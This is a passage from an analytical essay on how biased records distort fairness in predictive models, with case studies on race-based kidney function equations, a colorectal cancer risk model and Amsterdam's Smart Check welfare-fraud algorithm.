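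Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data on 25,918 felony arrests in an American county to predict rearrest from age and earlier arrests, with and without an indicator for heavily policed areas. Nobody knows who really reoffended, so they simulated reoffending. Leaving out the indicator predicted simulated reoffending better whenever they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas reoffend less. The case for leaving out the indicator therefore depends on whether that assumption is true.

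Their health example is stronger because it doesn't need simulated outcomes, although the patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues released are a synthetic copy of the originals. The example compares two models that predict cost. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, without demographics or past costs. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients.

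A developer can compute the first covariance from the records. The second involves the true outcome, so the developer usually has to infer its sign by reasoning about how the records were produced.

### Training on past investigations or hires

Selection bias creates a similar problem, because an agency that looks for fraud learns the truth only about the people it investigates. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 benefit recipients, 100 of whom commit fraud. Investigators check 50 people in group 0, mostly after good tip-offs, and find 20 cases. They check 400 people in group 1 on much weaker grounds and find 60.

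| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True fraud rate | 10% | 10% |
| Rate among people investigated | 40% | 15% |
| Rate if everyone else counts as honest | 2% | 6% |

A model trained only on the investigated cases will rate group 0 as riskier. If the developer adds everyone else to the data and labels them honest, group 1 will look three times as risky as group 0. Neither model's graph for the group feature is right, though both models use the same investigations.

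Biased records also distort evaluation. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the measured share of true cases a decision rule catches equals the real share multiplied by the ratio of real cases to recorded ones. In the example, investigators caught 20% of the fraud in group 0 and 60% in group 1. If the people they never checked count as honest, the measured share is 100% in both groups, so the agency appears even-handed.

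Hiring data have both versions of the problem. If the label is whether someone got the job, the model learns the employer's past preferences, including any prejudice. If the label is performance at work, only people who were hired have a label, just as only released defendants can be arrested again before trial. A model trained on those labels may favour women if the employer held them to a higher standard.

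### Defects that show in the graphs

Advocates of additive models can point to data problems that people found by reading the graphs. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, the opposite of what doctors would expect. The fault was in a sense in the labels, because the records showed which patients died under the care they received, while the hospital needed to know which patients would be in danger at home.

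Chang and colleagues found another example in intensive care records. One feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and the graph of risk dropped sharply at exactly 332, the average for all patients. Staff usually don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, so many low-risk patients had the same value. Blood pressure had similar dips near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors intervene when a reading passes a round number. An explainable boosting machine reproduced the drop at 332, but a smooth spline couldn't, and it underestimated the risk of patients with nearby values.

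These defects produced implausible shapes. Patients at 332 can be compared with those at 331 and 333, and no physiological process would make 332 safe. With asthma, the effect was in the wrong direction. The policing in world two instead produces a plausible shift. It moves everyone in group 1 one point along the arrests graph, which remains a straight line with a slope of 2. The group's own graph has only two heights, so it has no neighbouring values to compare and no shape that could look odd.

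Even the asthma effect was visible partly by luck. Suppose asthma by itself adds 0.6 to the log-odds of death and intensive care subtracts 0.4. The graph would then show asthma adding 0.2, which doctors would probably have accepted, although it is only a third of the true effect.

If bias in policing starts abruptly, it can give a feature's curve an implausible shape. Recorded risk might jump at the boundary of a patrol district, or on the date a new police campaign began. An auditor should look for such jumps, but their absence is little evidence against bias that affects a whole group evenly.

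### Evidence from outside the table

A small sample of true outcomes can distinguish the two worlds, which no amount of police records can do. If an auditor could learn the true outcomes of 100 randomly chosen residents of the city, a regression of those outcomes on arrests and group would estimate the group term to within about ±0.9. That is precise enough to tell 0, the value in world one, from −2, the value in world two.

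For fraud, random inspections come closest to an unbiased record. An agency that checks 1,000 random people in each group, and finds fraud among about 10% of them, can estimate the difference between the groups to within about 2.6 percentage points. Random selection removes selection bias because investigators no longer choose whom to check. Label bias remains if they judge the same facts more harshly in one group, which can happen wherever a finding depends on a caseworker's opinion, as in Amsterdam's welfare model.

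The alternatives to arrest records are surveys and independent measurements. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) note that the racial mix of violent offenders described by crime victims roughly matches that of people arrested. This is reassuring about the national average, but it doesn't show that everyone has the same chance of arrest. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. Studies that ask people about their own offending have mostly covered young people in a few places, and may not apply to older defendants elsewhere. Speeding is easier to measure. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research that estimated actual speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of tickets still varied between neighbourhoods.

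People who move can also provide evidence. Suppose members of group 1 leave the city for a town with ordinary policing. In world one, their later outcomes will match those of other people with the same record. In world two, their outcomes will be two points lower, because the old patrols inflated their past arrests but no extra patrols inflate their later outcomes. The test assumes that moving doesn't change how people behave and that the town doesn't police them more heavily than others.

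### Correcting the labels

If an organization knows how the records are wrong, it can correct them. In world two, it would subtract one point from group 1's arrests and two from its outcomes, so it would need to know each person's group when it makes the decision. Some medical formulas include race terms for a similar reason.

The size of the error is usually unknown, so correction methods have to estimate it from the data with the help of assumptions. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) estimates how often each group's labels are wrong and adjusts the training loss to match. On census income data with no added errors, its two methods lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and 81.2%, and raised measured unfairness from 0.5 to more than 3.5. On arrest data, again with no added errors, accuracy fell less, and unfairness dropped from 4.5 to 2.9 and 1.9. The paper suggests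 that the arrest labels may contain more human bias. This is possible, but the test can't confirm it because it measured unfairness against those same labels.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) has developers write their assumptions about bias as a short program in a language that combines logic and probability. They might assume that a lender's labels are always correct for one group and sometimes wrongly negative for the other. They might also assume that a feature is distorted, as when "days worked in the past three years" stands for job stability and counts against women who took maternity leave. Critics can see and change these assumptions, which may still be wrong.

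The most ambitious recent attempt is by Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*. They try to recover the decision each person deserved from records of the decisions people got. This requires three main assumptions:

- Among people with the same other features, the deserved decision does not depend on the group.
- Errors go one way in each group. Nobody in the disadvantaged group gets a favourable decision undeservedly, and nobody in the advantaged group is wrongly refused one.
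- Some further feature helps to predict the deserved decision but has no influence on the errors.

The first two assumptions imply that, for any set of features, the deserved rate of favourable decisions lies between the two groups' recorded rates. If the recorded rates are equal, the assumptions rule out unfairness. This is sensible when the features are sound and only the decisions are biased, but it gives the wrong answer in world two. The group graph there is flat, so the method would correct nothing. But the first assumption is false, because residents of group 1 have offended less than residents of group 0 with the same number of arrests. Zhang and colleagues provide ways to test how sensitive the results are to failures of the assumptions, but an analyst still has to decide from other evidence how large a failure to allow for.

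## Race terms in medical formulas

For more than two decades, the standard American formulas for estimating kidney function included a published factor for being Black. They are therefore a long test of what happens when doctors can see that a formula depends on race. Researchers can also check the formulas' errors for each group, because they can measure kidney function independently, which they can't do for offending.

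### A formula that adds up on the log scale

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of blood plasma that the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size. A rate below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their rate falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Measuring GFR means infusing a tracer and timing how fast it leaves the body. This is slow and expensive, so laboratories instead estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly.

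Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, list the coefficients of the equation that became standard after 2009. For a man with a creatinine level of $c$ milligrams per decilitre, it is

$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \min(c/0.9,\,1)^{-0.411} \times \max(c/0.9,\,1)^{-1.209} \times 0.9929^{\text{age}} \times 1.159^{B}$$

where $B$ is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for anyone else. The minimum and maximum let the creatinine curve bend at 0.9. (Women have slightly different creatinine constants and an extra factor of 1.018.) Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

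$$\log \text{eGFR} = \log 141 + f(c) + \text{age}\cdot\log 0.9929 + B\cdot\log 1.159$$

This is an additive model, apart from a pair term for creatinine and sex. Race is not in that term, so its own graph shows its full effect on the estimate. In natural logarithms, the graph is 0.148 higher for Black patients than for non-Black patients, and each year of age subtracts 0.0071. A Black patient therefore got the same estimate as a non-Black patient with the same creatinine who was 21 years younger.

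### Where the race factors came from

In *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (2023), Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware trace the factor to an equation from 1999. Its developers ran a stepwise regression on 1,070 of the 1,628 kidney patients whose GFR had been measured in a trial of low-protein diets. Black patients had a higher measured GFR than white patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, so a four-variable version of the equation multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.21. Study staff had recorded "ethnicity" by skin colour, and the developers counted 87 Hispanic, 17 Asian and 23 other patients as white. The developers cited studies in which Black people had more muscle to support the factor, but Mohottige and colleagues consider those studies badly flawed.

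The 2009 equation used data from 8,254 people in ten studies, 2,601 of them Black. At the same creatinine, age and sex, measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher in the Black participants, which gave the factor of 1.159. One trial supplied 1,807 of the Black participants. It enrolled people with high blood pressure and reduced kidney function but no one with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease.

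The equation later performed poorly in Ghana and South Africa. In two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe, the race factor made the estimates substantially too high. The height of the race graph described the people in the development data and did not apply to others whom a doctor might also call Black.

Defenders of the factor warned that without it, laboratories would underestimate many Black patients' kidney function, and doctors might diagnose disease that wasn't there or withhold drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Critics replied that the higher estimates it produced could delay a Black patient's referral to a specialist or a transplant list. Black Americans are already more than three times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Critics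 also asked what doctors should do for a patient with a white mother and a Black father, a case the guidelines didn't cover.

### Race in other medical tools

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, brought this criticism to a wide medical audience with a list of 13 entries from across medicine. Some of them are:

| Tool | What race changes | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure risk score | Adds 3 points of risk for patients who are not Black | Less care for Black patients |
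| Heart surgery calculator | Raises the risk of death for a low-risk bypass patient from 0.492% to 0.586% if the patient is Black | Surgeons may advise Black patients against surgery |
| Vaginal birth after a caesarean | Lowers the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women | Doctors may offer them a vaginal birth less often |
| STONE score for kidney stones | Adds 3 of 13 possible points for patients who are not Black | Less thorough examination of Black patients |
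| American fracture calculator | Multiplies women's risk by 0.43 if Black, 0.50 if Asian and 0.53 if Hispanic | Later treatment for weak bones |

The sign of a race term doesn't show whom it hurts. The heart failure score rates Black patients as lower-risk and the surgery calculator rates them as higher-risk, yet Vyas and colleagues worry that both could keep Black patients from getting care. Doctors have more reason to treat a patient with a high risk of dying from heart failure, but less reason to operate on one with a high risk of dying in surgery.

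The evidence for the race terms also varies. When other researchers tested the STONE score on new patients, race did not predict kidney stones. In the birth calculator's data, marital status and insurance type also correlated with success, but the developers left them out and kept race and ethnicity.

Vyas and colleagues object to turning a correlation into a correction without knowing what race stands for. They don't want doctors to ignore race, and they accept that developers usually followed a defensible statistical procedure. They propose asking whether robust evidence supports the correction, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains the difference, and whether the correction would relieve or worsen health inequities. The muscle explanation for the kidney factor was a weak answer to the second question, and the fear of delayed transplants concerned the third.

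### Testing the equations against measured kidney function

Inker and colleagues could address the first question directly. They compared several equations with measured GFR in 4,050 people from 12 studies, 579 of whom were Black. One was the 2009 equation. Another was the same equation with its race factor deleted, which some hospitals had already adopted. A third was a new equation fitted to the 2009 development data without race. They also tested cystatin C, a different substance in the blood that the kidneys filter. The errors below are medians, with a plus sign where the estimate was too high:

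| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, non-Black participants | Difference | Within 30% of measured GFR (Black / non-Black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | +3.2 | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| Race factor deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | −7.6 | 86.4% / 89.5% |
| Refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | −7.6 | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| Cystatin C, no race | +0.1 | −0.7 | +0.8 | 84.6% / 88.9% |
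| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race | −0.1 | +2.9 | −3.0 | 90.5% / 90.8% |

Deleting the race factor left Black participants' estimates 7.1 too low, so the factor corrected a real difference, but it was too large. A factor of roughly 1.11, interpolated from the top two rows, would have made the errors about equal in this sample.

Refitting left the same difference between the groups as deletion did. Creatinine, age and sex reveal little about which group a person belongs to, unlike neighbourhood in the invented city. Without a good proxy, refitting mostly moves everyone's estimate to a compromise between the two groups that depends on the share of Black people in the data. When Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black participants from 0 to 100%, the error in each group changed but the difference between the groups did not.

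Deleting the race term gives every patient the non-Black value. Zeroing a centred graph would make every estimate about 1.05 times what deletion gives, because Black people made up 31.5% of the development data.

The refitted equation shows a slight proxy effect, because part of the race effect has moved into the age curve. Black participants in the development data were older on average (53 years against 44), and the yearly factor for age rose from 0.9929 to 0.9938 when race was removed. For a non-Black man with a creatinine of 0.9, the new equation's estimate is 8% higher than the old one's at age 80 but less than 3% higher at age 20.

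Estimates from cystatin C were nearly unbiased in both groups without a race term, although individual estimates were no more precise. Combining cystatin C with creatinine gave the highest share of estimates within 30% for both groups. A better feature can therefore make a correction unnecessary, but laboratories measure cystatin C much less often than creatinine. Genetic ancestry does not remove the need for a correction. A separate study by Hsu and colleagues found that using ancestry in place of race gave similar estimates from creatinine, according to HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race*. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that the racial difference in that study persisted after Hsu's team allowed for several other influences on creatinine.

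The validation participants were mostly fairly healthy, with an average measured GFR of 76. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* looked at Black patients nearer the levels that matter for transplants, whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45 and averaged 31.8. The 2009 equation gave them 34.9 on average with the race factor and 30.1 without it. The refitted equation would have given about 32, based on its published coefficients. Deleting the factor from the 2009 equation therefore reduced the average error for these sicker patients, although it increased the error across the general range of kidney function.

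### What changed after 2021

A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt the refitted creatinine equation, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. The federation of European laboratories instead kept the 2009 equation without the Black factor, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. The European federation also explicitly recommended wider use of cystatin C, which the American task force seems to have favoured too.

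The choice affects who counts as ill. Inker and colleagues applied the equations to a national health survey and estimated how many American adults had chronic kidney disease:

| Equation | Black adults | Non-Black adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 4.56 million (14.3%) | 25.17 million (11.7%) |
| Race factor deleted | 5.65 million (17.8%) | 25.17 million (11.7%) |
| Refitted without race | 5.18 million (16.3%) | 22.02 million (10.3%) |

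Refitting adds about 600,000 Black adults to the count and removes more than 3 million others. Some of the added patients will get earlier treatment, and some will get a diagnosis they don't need. The main danger for the people it removes is a missed diagnosis.

Drug dosing raises the same trade-off, because some medicines are unsafe at a low GFR. In the same projections, refitting moves about 40,000 more Black adults below a GFR of 30 and about 290,000 non-Black adults above it. Doctors might withhold a useful drug from someone in the first group or give an unsafe one to someone in the second. These figures are counts of people who cross a threshold, and there is much less evidence about their later outcomes than there is for transplants.

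A small change in estimated GFR can shift by years when a patient starts accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.6, the 2009 equation gives a GFR of 21.4, which is too high to start. Deleting the race factor gives 18.5 and the refitted equation gives 19.7, so he would qualify under either.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, barred race-based estimates in June 2022, but the ban did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. According to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, its board approved a remedy that December, which took effect on January 5, 2023. Hospitals had to search the records of Black patients on their lists for old results that would have qualified them sooner,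 and credit those patients with the lost time. The formula's openness helped, because anyone with an old creatinine result could recompute the estimate without race.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's effect in records of 181,314 transplant candidates, as HealthDay (2026) reports. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received credits, and the median credit was 1.7 years. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate among other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then declined at the same slow pace. The study compared periods without randomizing anyone, so the rise could have another cause, but that cause would have to have started at about the same time and affected mainly Black candidates.

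Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit. This remedy for a biased formula depended on incomplete records. Some candidates had no earlier kidney tests because doctors first discovered their disease when their kidneys failed. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some hospitals may have had more resources to search for records. At the hospital studied in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of 274 eligible patients got time back, and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory documents.

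### A race term that compensates for poor records

Measurement bias can act like a constant shift, as with creatinine, where the same reading corresponds to a higher GFR in one group. A single group term can correct this shift. Records can also be less reliable in one group, which requires a different correction.

Suppose that in the second version of the city, where $y = 2x$ plus noise, clerks record group 1's arrests with an additional random error of variance 1. Half of the variation in that group's records is now error, so the best-fitting line for group 1 is $1 + r$, where $r$ is the recorded value, while for group 0 it remains $2r$. For a record of 0, the predicted outcome is 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 0. For a record of 3, it is 4 in group 1 and 6 in group 0. A clean record therefore lowers the prediction less in group 1, and a bad record raises it less. An additive model can represent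 this difference in slope only with a pair term for group and arrests.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, argue that family history of cancer is such a record. They used a study of 77,836 adults from the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black, who had not had colorectal cancer. Fewer Black participants than white participants reported a relative with the disease (5.9% against 8.4%), and more did not know (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

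Zink and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions with the features of a government risk calculator, such as age, earlier screening and smoking. One left out race. The other added race and a pair term for race and family history. Converted to log-odds, its estimates for otherwise identical people are:

| | No reported family history | Reported family history |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0 | +0.59 |
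| Black participants | +0.32 | +0.34 |

A reported family history raised a white participant's odds by 80% but a Black participant's by only 2%. This resembles the pattern in the city. Averaged over everyone, race adds about 0.28 to the score, and a higher score here leads to cancer screening.

Adding race raised the model's area under the curve only from 0.606 to 0.613 on Zink and colleagues' held-out data, but it changed the choice of patients far more. Black people made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half under the model without race and 74.4% under the model with it. The model without race also underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Removing race from this model would therefore have sent fewer Black patients to screening.

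The evidence that race improves these predictions is stronger than the evidence that missing family histories are the reason. If family history were as common among Black participants as among white ones, about 2.7% of the Black participants without a recorded history would have an unrecorded one. Including them in the comparison group would lower the odds ratio for family history from 1.74, the estimate for white participants in a simpler model, to about 1.71. The estimate for Black participants was 0.98, with an upper confidence limit of 1.29. Almost half of the Black participants without a recorded history would need to have an unrecorded one to lower the odds ratio from 1.74 to even 1.29.

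False reports could weaken the association much more, for example if people mistook a relative's other cancer for colorectal cancer. Differences in screening could also contribute. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other factors probably raise Black participants' risk. Their results held when they added income, education and insurance, coded family history differently and changed the definition of the outcome. These checks support the prediction but can't show exactly what race stands for. Vyas and colleagues want to know that before anyone uses a race term.

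Another objection to using race is that it can misstate an individual patient's risk. The model adds almost nothing to the predicted risk of a Black woman who knows for certain that her mother and brother had colorectal cancer, because it gives her report the same low weight as the average report in her group. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the concern that such models apply group averages to individuals and make a social category look biological, as well as the opposing concern that leaving race out can make predictions worse for everyone, especially minorities. Better interviews about family history would help with both problems, and Zink and colleagues call for better data. Until then, a hospital has to choose between a model that gets some individuals' risk wrong because of their race and one that underestimates the risk of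 Black patients as a group.

Each of the race terms in the STONE score, the cancer model and the kidney equation would appear on a graph as two points at different heights. Race did not predict kidney stones in new patients, so the STONE term probably encoded an error. The cancer model's term corrected an underestimate. The kidney term compensated for a real difference in creatinine, but it overcorrected and delayed transplants. Researchers couldn't distinguish these cases from the heights alone and needed tracer measurements, cancer registries and tests on new patients. The kidney term was visible in the equation for 22 years before American specialists agreed to remove it.

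## Amsterdam's model for checking welfare applications

Amsterdam's Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine that selected welfare applications for closer inspection. Its developers left out nationality, sex and age, so it had no term like the race term that anyone could see in the kidney equation. In tests, it still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The city adjusted the training data and tried the model on real applicants in 2023, but found that the bias had reversed and abandoned the project.

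Much of what outsiders know about the case comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model through a public records request and had the city run tests for it. Its *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article produced with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, adds interviews with the people involved.

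### What the model was for

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, told the journalists that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first reading, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. One internal document projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

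Amsterdam had reasons to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

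Smart Check used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks but were not automatically rejected. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee first checked whether the application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

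In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) doubt that either precaution was enough. They see no clean way to exclude proxies, because features differ only in how strongly they correlate with protected attributes. They also call the EBM partly a black box, because even experts find it hard to follow the statistics that produce each feature's score, and the city could justify a flag only in statistical terms. This complaint is fair on behalf of an applicant who wants to contest a flag, but it matters less to an auditor, who can look up every score in the model's files.

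### Training on past investigations

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The label was whether a case had been "investigation-worthy", which is broader than fraud. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so the model could have learned any bias in the investigators' judgments.

More than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The model's scores could still rank ordinary applicants correctly, but because of this difference, a score of 0.56 would not mean that an ordinary applicant had a 56% chance of deserving an investigation.

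### The first test

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were wrong.

People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women more than men and Dutch nationals more than others.

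The model had no graph for nationality or sex, so the analysts could not have got these results by reading the graphs. They needed to know each applicant's group and to have a second judgment on the flagged cases.

For the first model, Lighthouse Reports compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate: flagged people among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
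| False positive share: wrongly flagged people among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged people among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged people among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, while the fourth suggests that it was unfair to Dutch ones. The percentages imply these counts for every 100 applicants:

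| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 20.9 | 35.4 |
| Wrongly flagged | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Missed | 26.1 | 24.3 |
| Correctly left alone | 39.3 | 22.6 |

In these data, 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants are labeled as meriting investigation. These shares are high, as they are in the training data, so the false positive rates are probably a poor guide to how often an ordinary innocent applicant would have been flagged. The gap between the groups may also partly reflect how investigators applied the label.

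### Why the measures conflict

The city chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought that using the false discovery rate would put too much emphasis on the efficiency of the predictions. The false positive share was also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because it requires only the group totals and a verdict on the people the model flagged. The false positive rate also requires knowing which *unflagged* people were innocent, and nobody had reinvestigated them.

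But wrongly flagging an equal share of each group's applicants can leave innocent people facing unequal risks. If the city had reduced wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants from 17.7 to 13.7 per 100, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant. This is because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants counted as innocent. If nothing else changed, the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would also have fallen to 28%, nearly doubling the gap between the groups on that measure.

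The connection between the measures is exact. If $r$ is the share of a group that merits investigation and $c$ is the share of those cases that the model catches, then

$$\text{false positive rate} = c \times \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{\text{false discovery rate}}{1-\text{false discovery rate}}$$

With $r$ at 47% and 60%, a model that caught the same share of cases in both groups and had equal false discovery rates would have a false positive rate about 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants. The false positive rates could be equal only if the model made no wrongful flags or caught no cases.

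Better features or labels could reduce bias by several definitions at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. If a better model made half as many wrongful flags in each group and kept all the correct ones, the gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 percentage points to 9, the gap in false discovery rates from 6.3 to 4.7, and the gap in flag rates from 18.5 to 16.5. The formula only rules out equality on every measure at once when $r$ differs. Trade-offs are hard to avoid, though, when a developer only moves a cutoff or reweights the data.

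### How the reweighting worked

To reduce the bias against migrants, the developers changed how much each training case counted:

| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | More weight | Less weight |
| Not investigation-worthy | Less weight | More weight |

A common way to set such weights is to divide the label's share in the whole data set by its share in the person's group. Suppose the training data had equally many Western and non-Western cases, and 45% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases were labelled investigation-worthy, or 52.5% overall. Each investigation-worthy case would then get a weight of 52.5/45, or 1.17, if Western, and 52.5/60, or 0.88, if non-Western. The other cases would get weights of 0.86 if Western and 1.19 if non-Western. After weighting, 52.5% of each group is investigation-worthy, so nationality alone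 no longer predicts the label. When an EBM trained on these data fits each small tree, it follows the heavily weighted cases more closely.

These weights have the same effect as adding 0.30 to the log-odds of every Western applicant's risk and subtracting 0.30 from every non-Western applicant's. The relationship between the features and the label stays the same within each group. But nationality is not one of the model's features, so the model can reproduce the shift only through features that correlate with nationality. If income or housing already explained part of the original difference, a shift of this size is larger than needed, and the model may start to penalize features typical of Western applicants. Similarly, in the invented city, neighbourhood became a proxy in the opposite direction when a penalty forced the groups' average scores to be equal.

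The reweighting achieved its aim on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. In the Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

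The improvement widened other disparities that the city's chosen measure did not capture. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The developers had not tried to correct other biases, and the bias against men remained. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

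Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in writing that weights based on nationality could reduce bias against migrants overall while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Checking each combination of traits would mean comparing smaller and smaller groups, in which differences are harder to detect.

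### The 2023 pilot

The sources give different dates for the pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register lists April to July and gives September as the end date. According to the Pulitzer Center article, officials had scheduled the start for March 2023. Meuwese and colleagues write that the pilot was introduced in 2022, perhaps because they counted the earlier test. They say the decision not to use the model came in early 2024.

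Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in the autumn of 2024, but this must be a mistake, since Meuwese and colleagues had already described it in March of that year as stopped.

The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model flagged more people than the old process would have, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Applicants with children also fared worse than those without.

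It is unclear whether the city could compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old process, so no such comparison was possible. If Lighthouse is right, the city could only compare the pilot with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

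### Why the bias may have reversed

The cutoff was probably too low. If half of the training cases and 7% of ordinary applicants merited investigation, and cases of each kind looked the same in both populations, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real chance of about 9%. The city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56% chance. This could explain the excess of investigations. Lighthouse Reports considers the excess easy to fix but the reversal less straightforward.

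The cutoff might still have contributed to the reversal. A group with more widely spread scores tends to have more people above a high cutoff but fewer above a low one. A cutoff that was low relative to the pilot's scores could therefore have changed which group was wrongly flagged more often.

The applicants may also have changed. The reweighted model had no separate adjustment for nationality, so its equal results depended on the mix of features among the people in the test. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30% of people with some feature and 10% of people without it. If 20% of Dutch applicants and 20% of other applicants have the feature, the false positive share is 14% in both groups. If the feature's prevalence then rises to 40% among Dutch applicants only, their false positive share rises to 18%, 29% higher than the other group's, even though neither the model nor the cutoff has changed.

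Reweighting could have made such a reversal more likely by making some features proxies in the opposite direction. It is a less obvious explanation for the new bias against women, because the developers did not reweight by sex. But it could still have contributed to that bias through features linked to both sex and nationality, as may have happened with parents.

The reviewers may also have caused the shift in measured bias. A flag counts as wrong when the person who checks it finds no reason to investigate. Experts made that judgment without consequences in the first test, whereas employees made it about live applications in the pilot. If the employees dismissed flags on women and Dutch nationals more readily, the measured bias would have shifted even if the model had flagged the same people.

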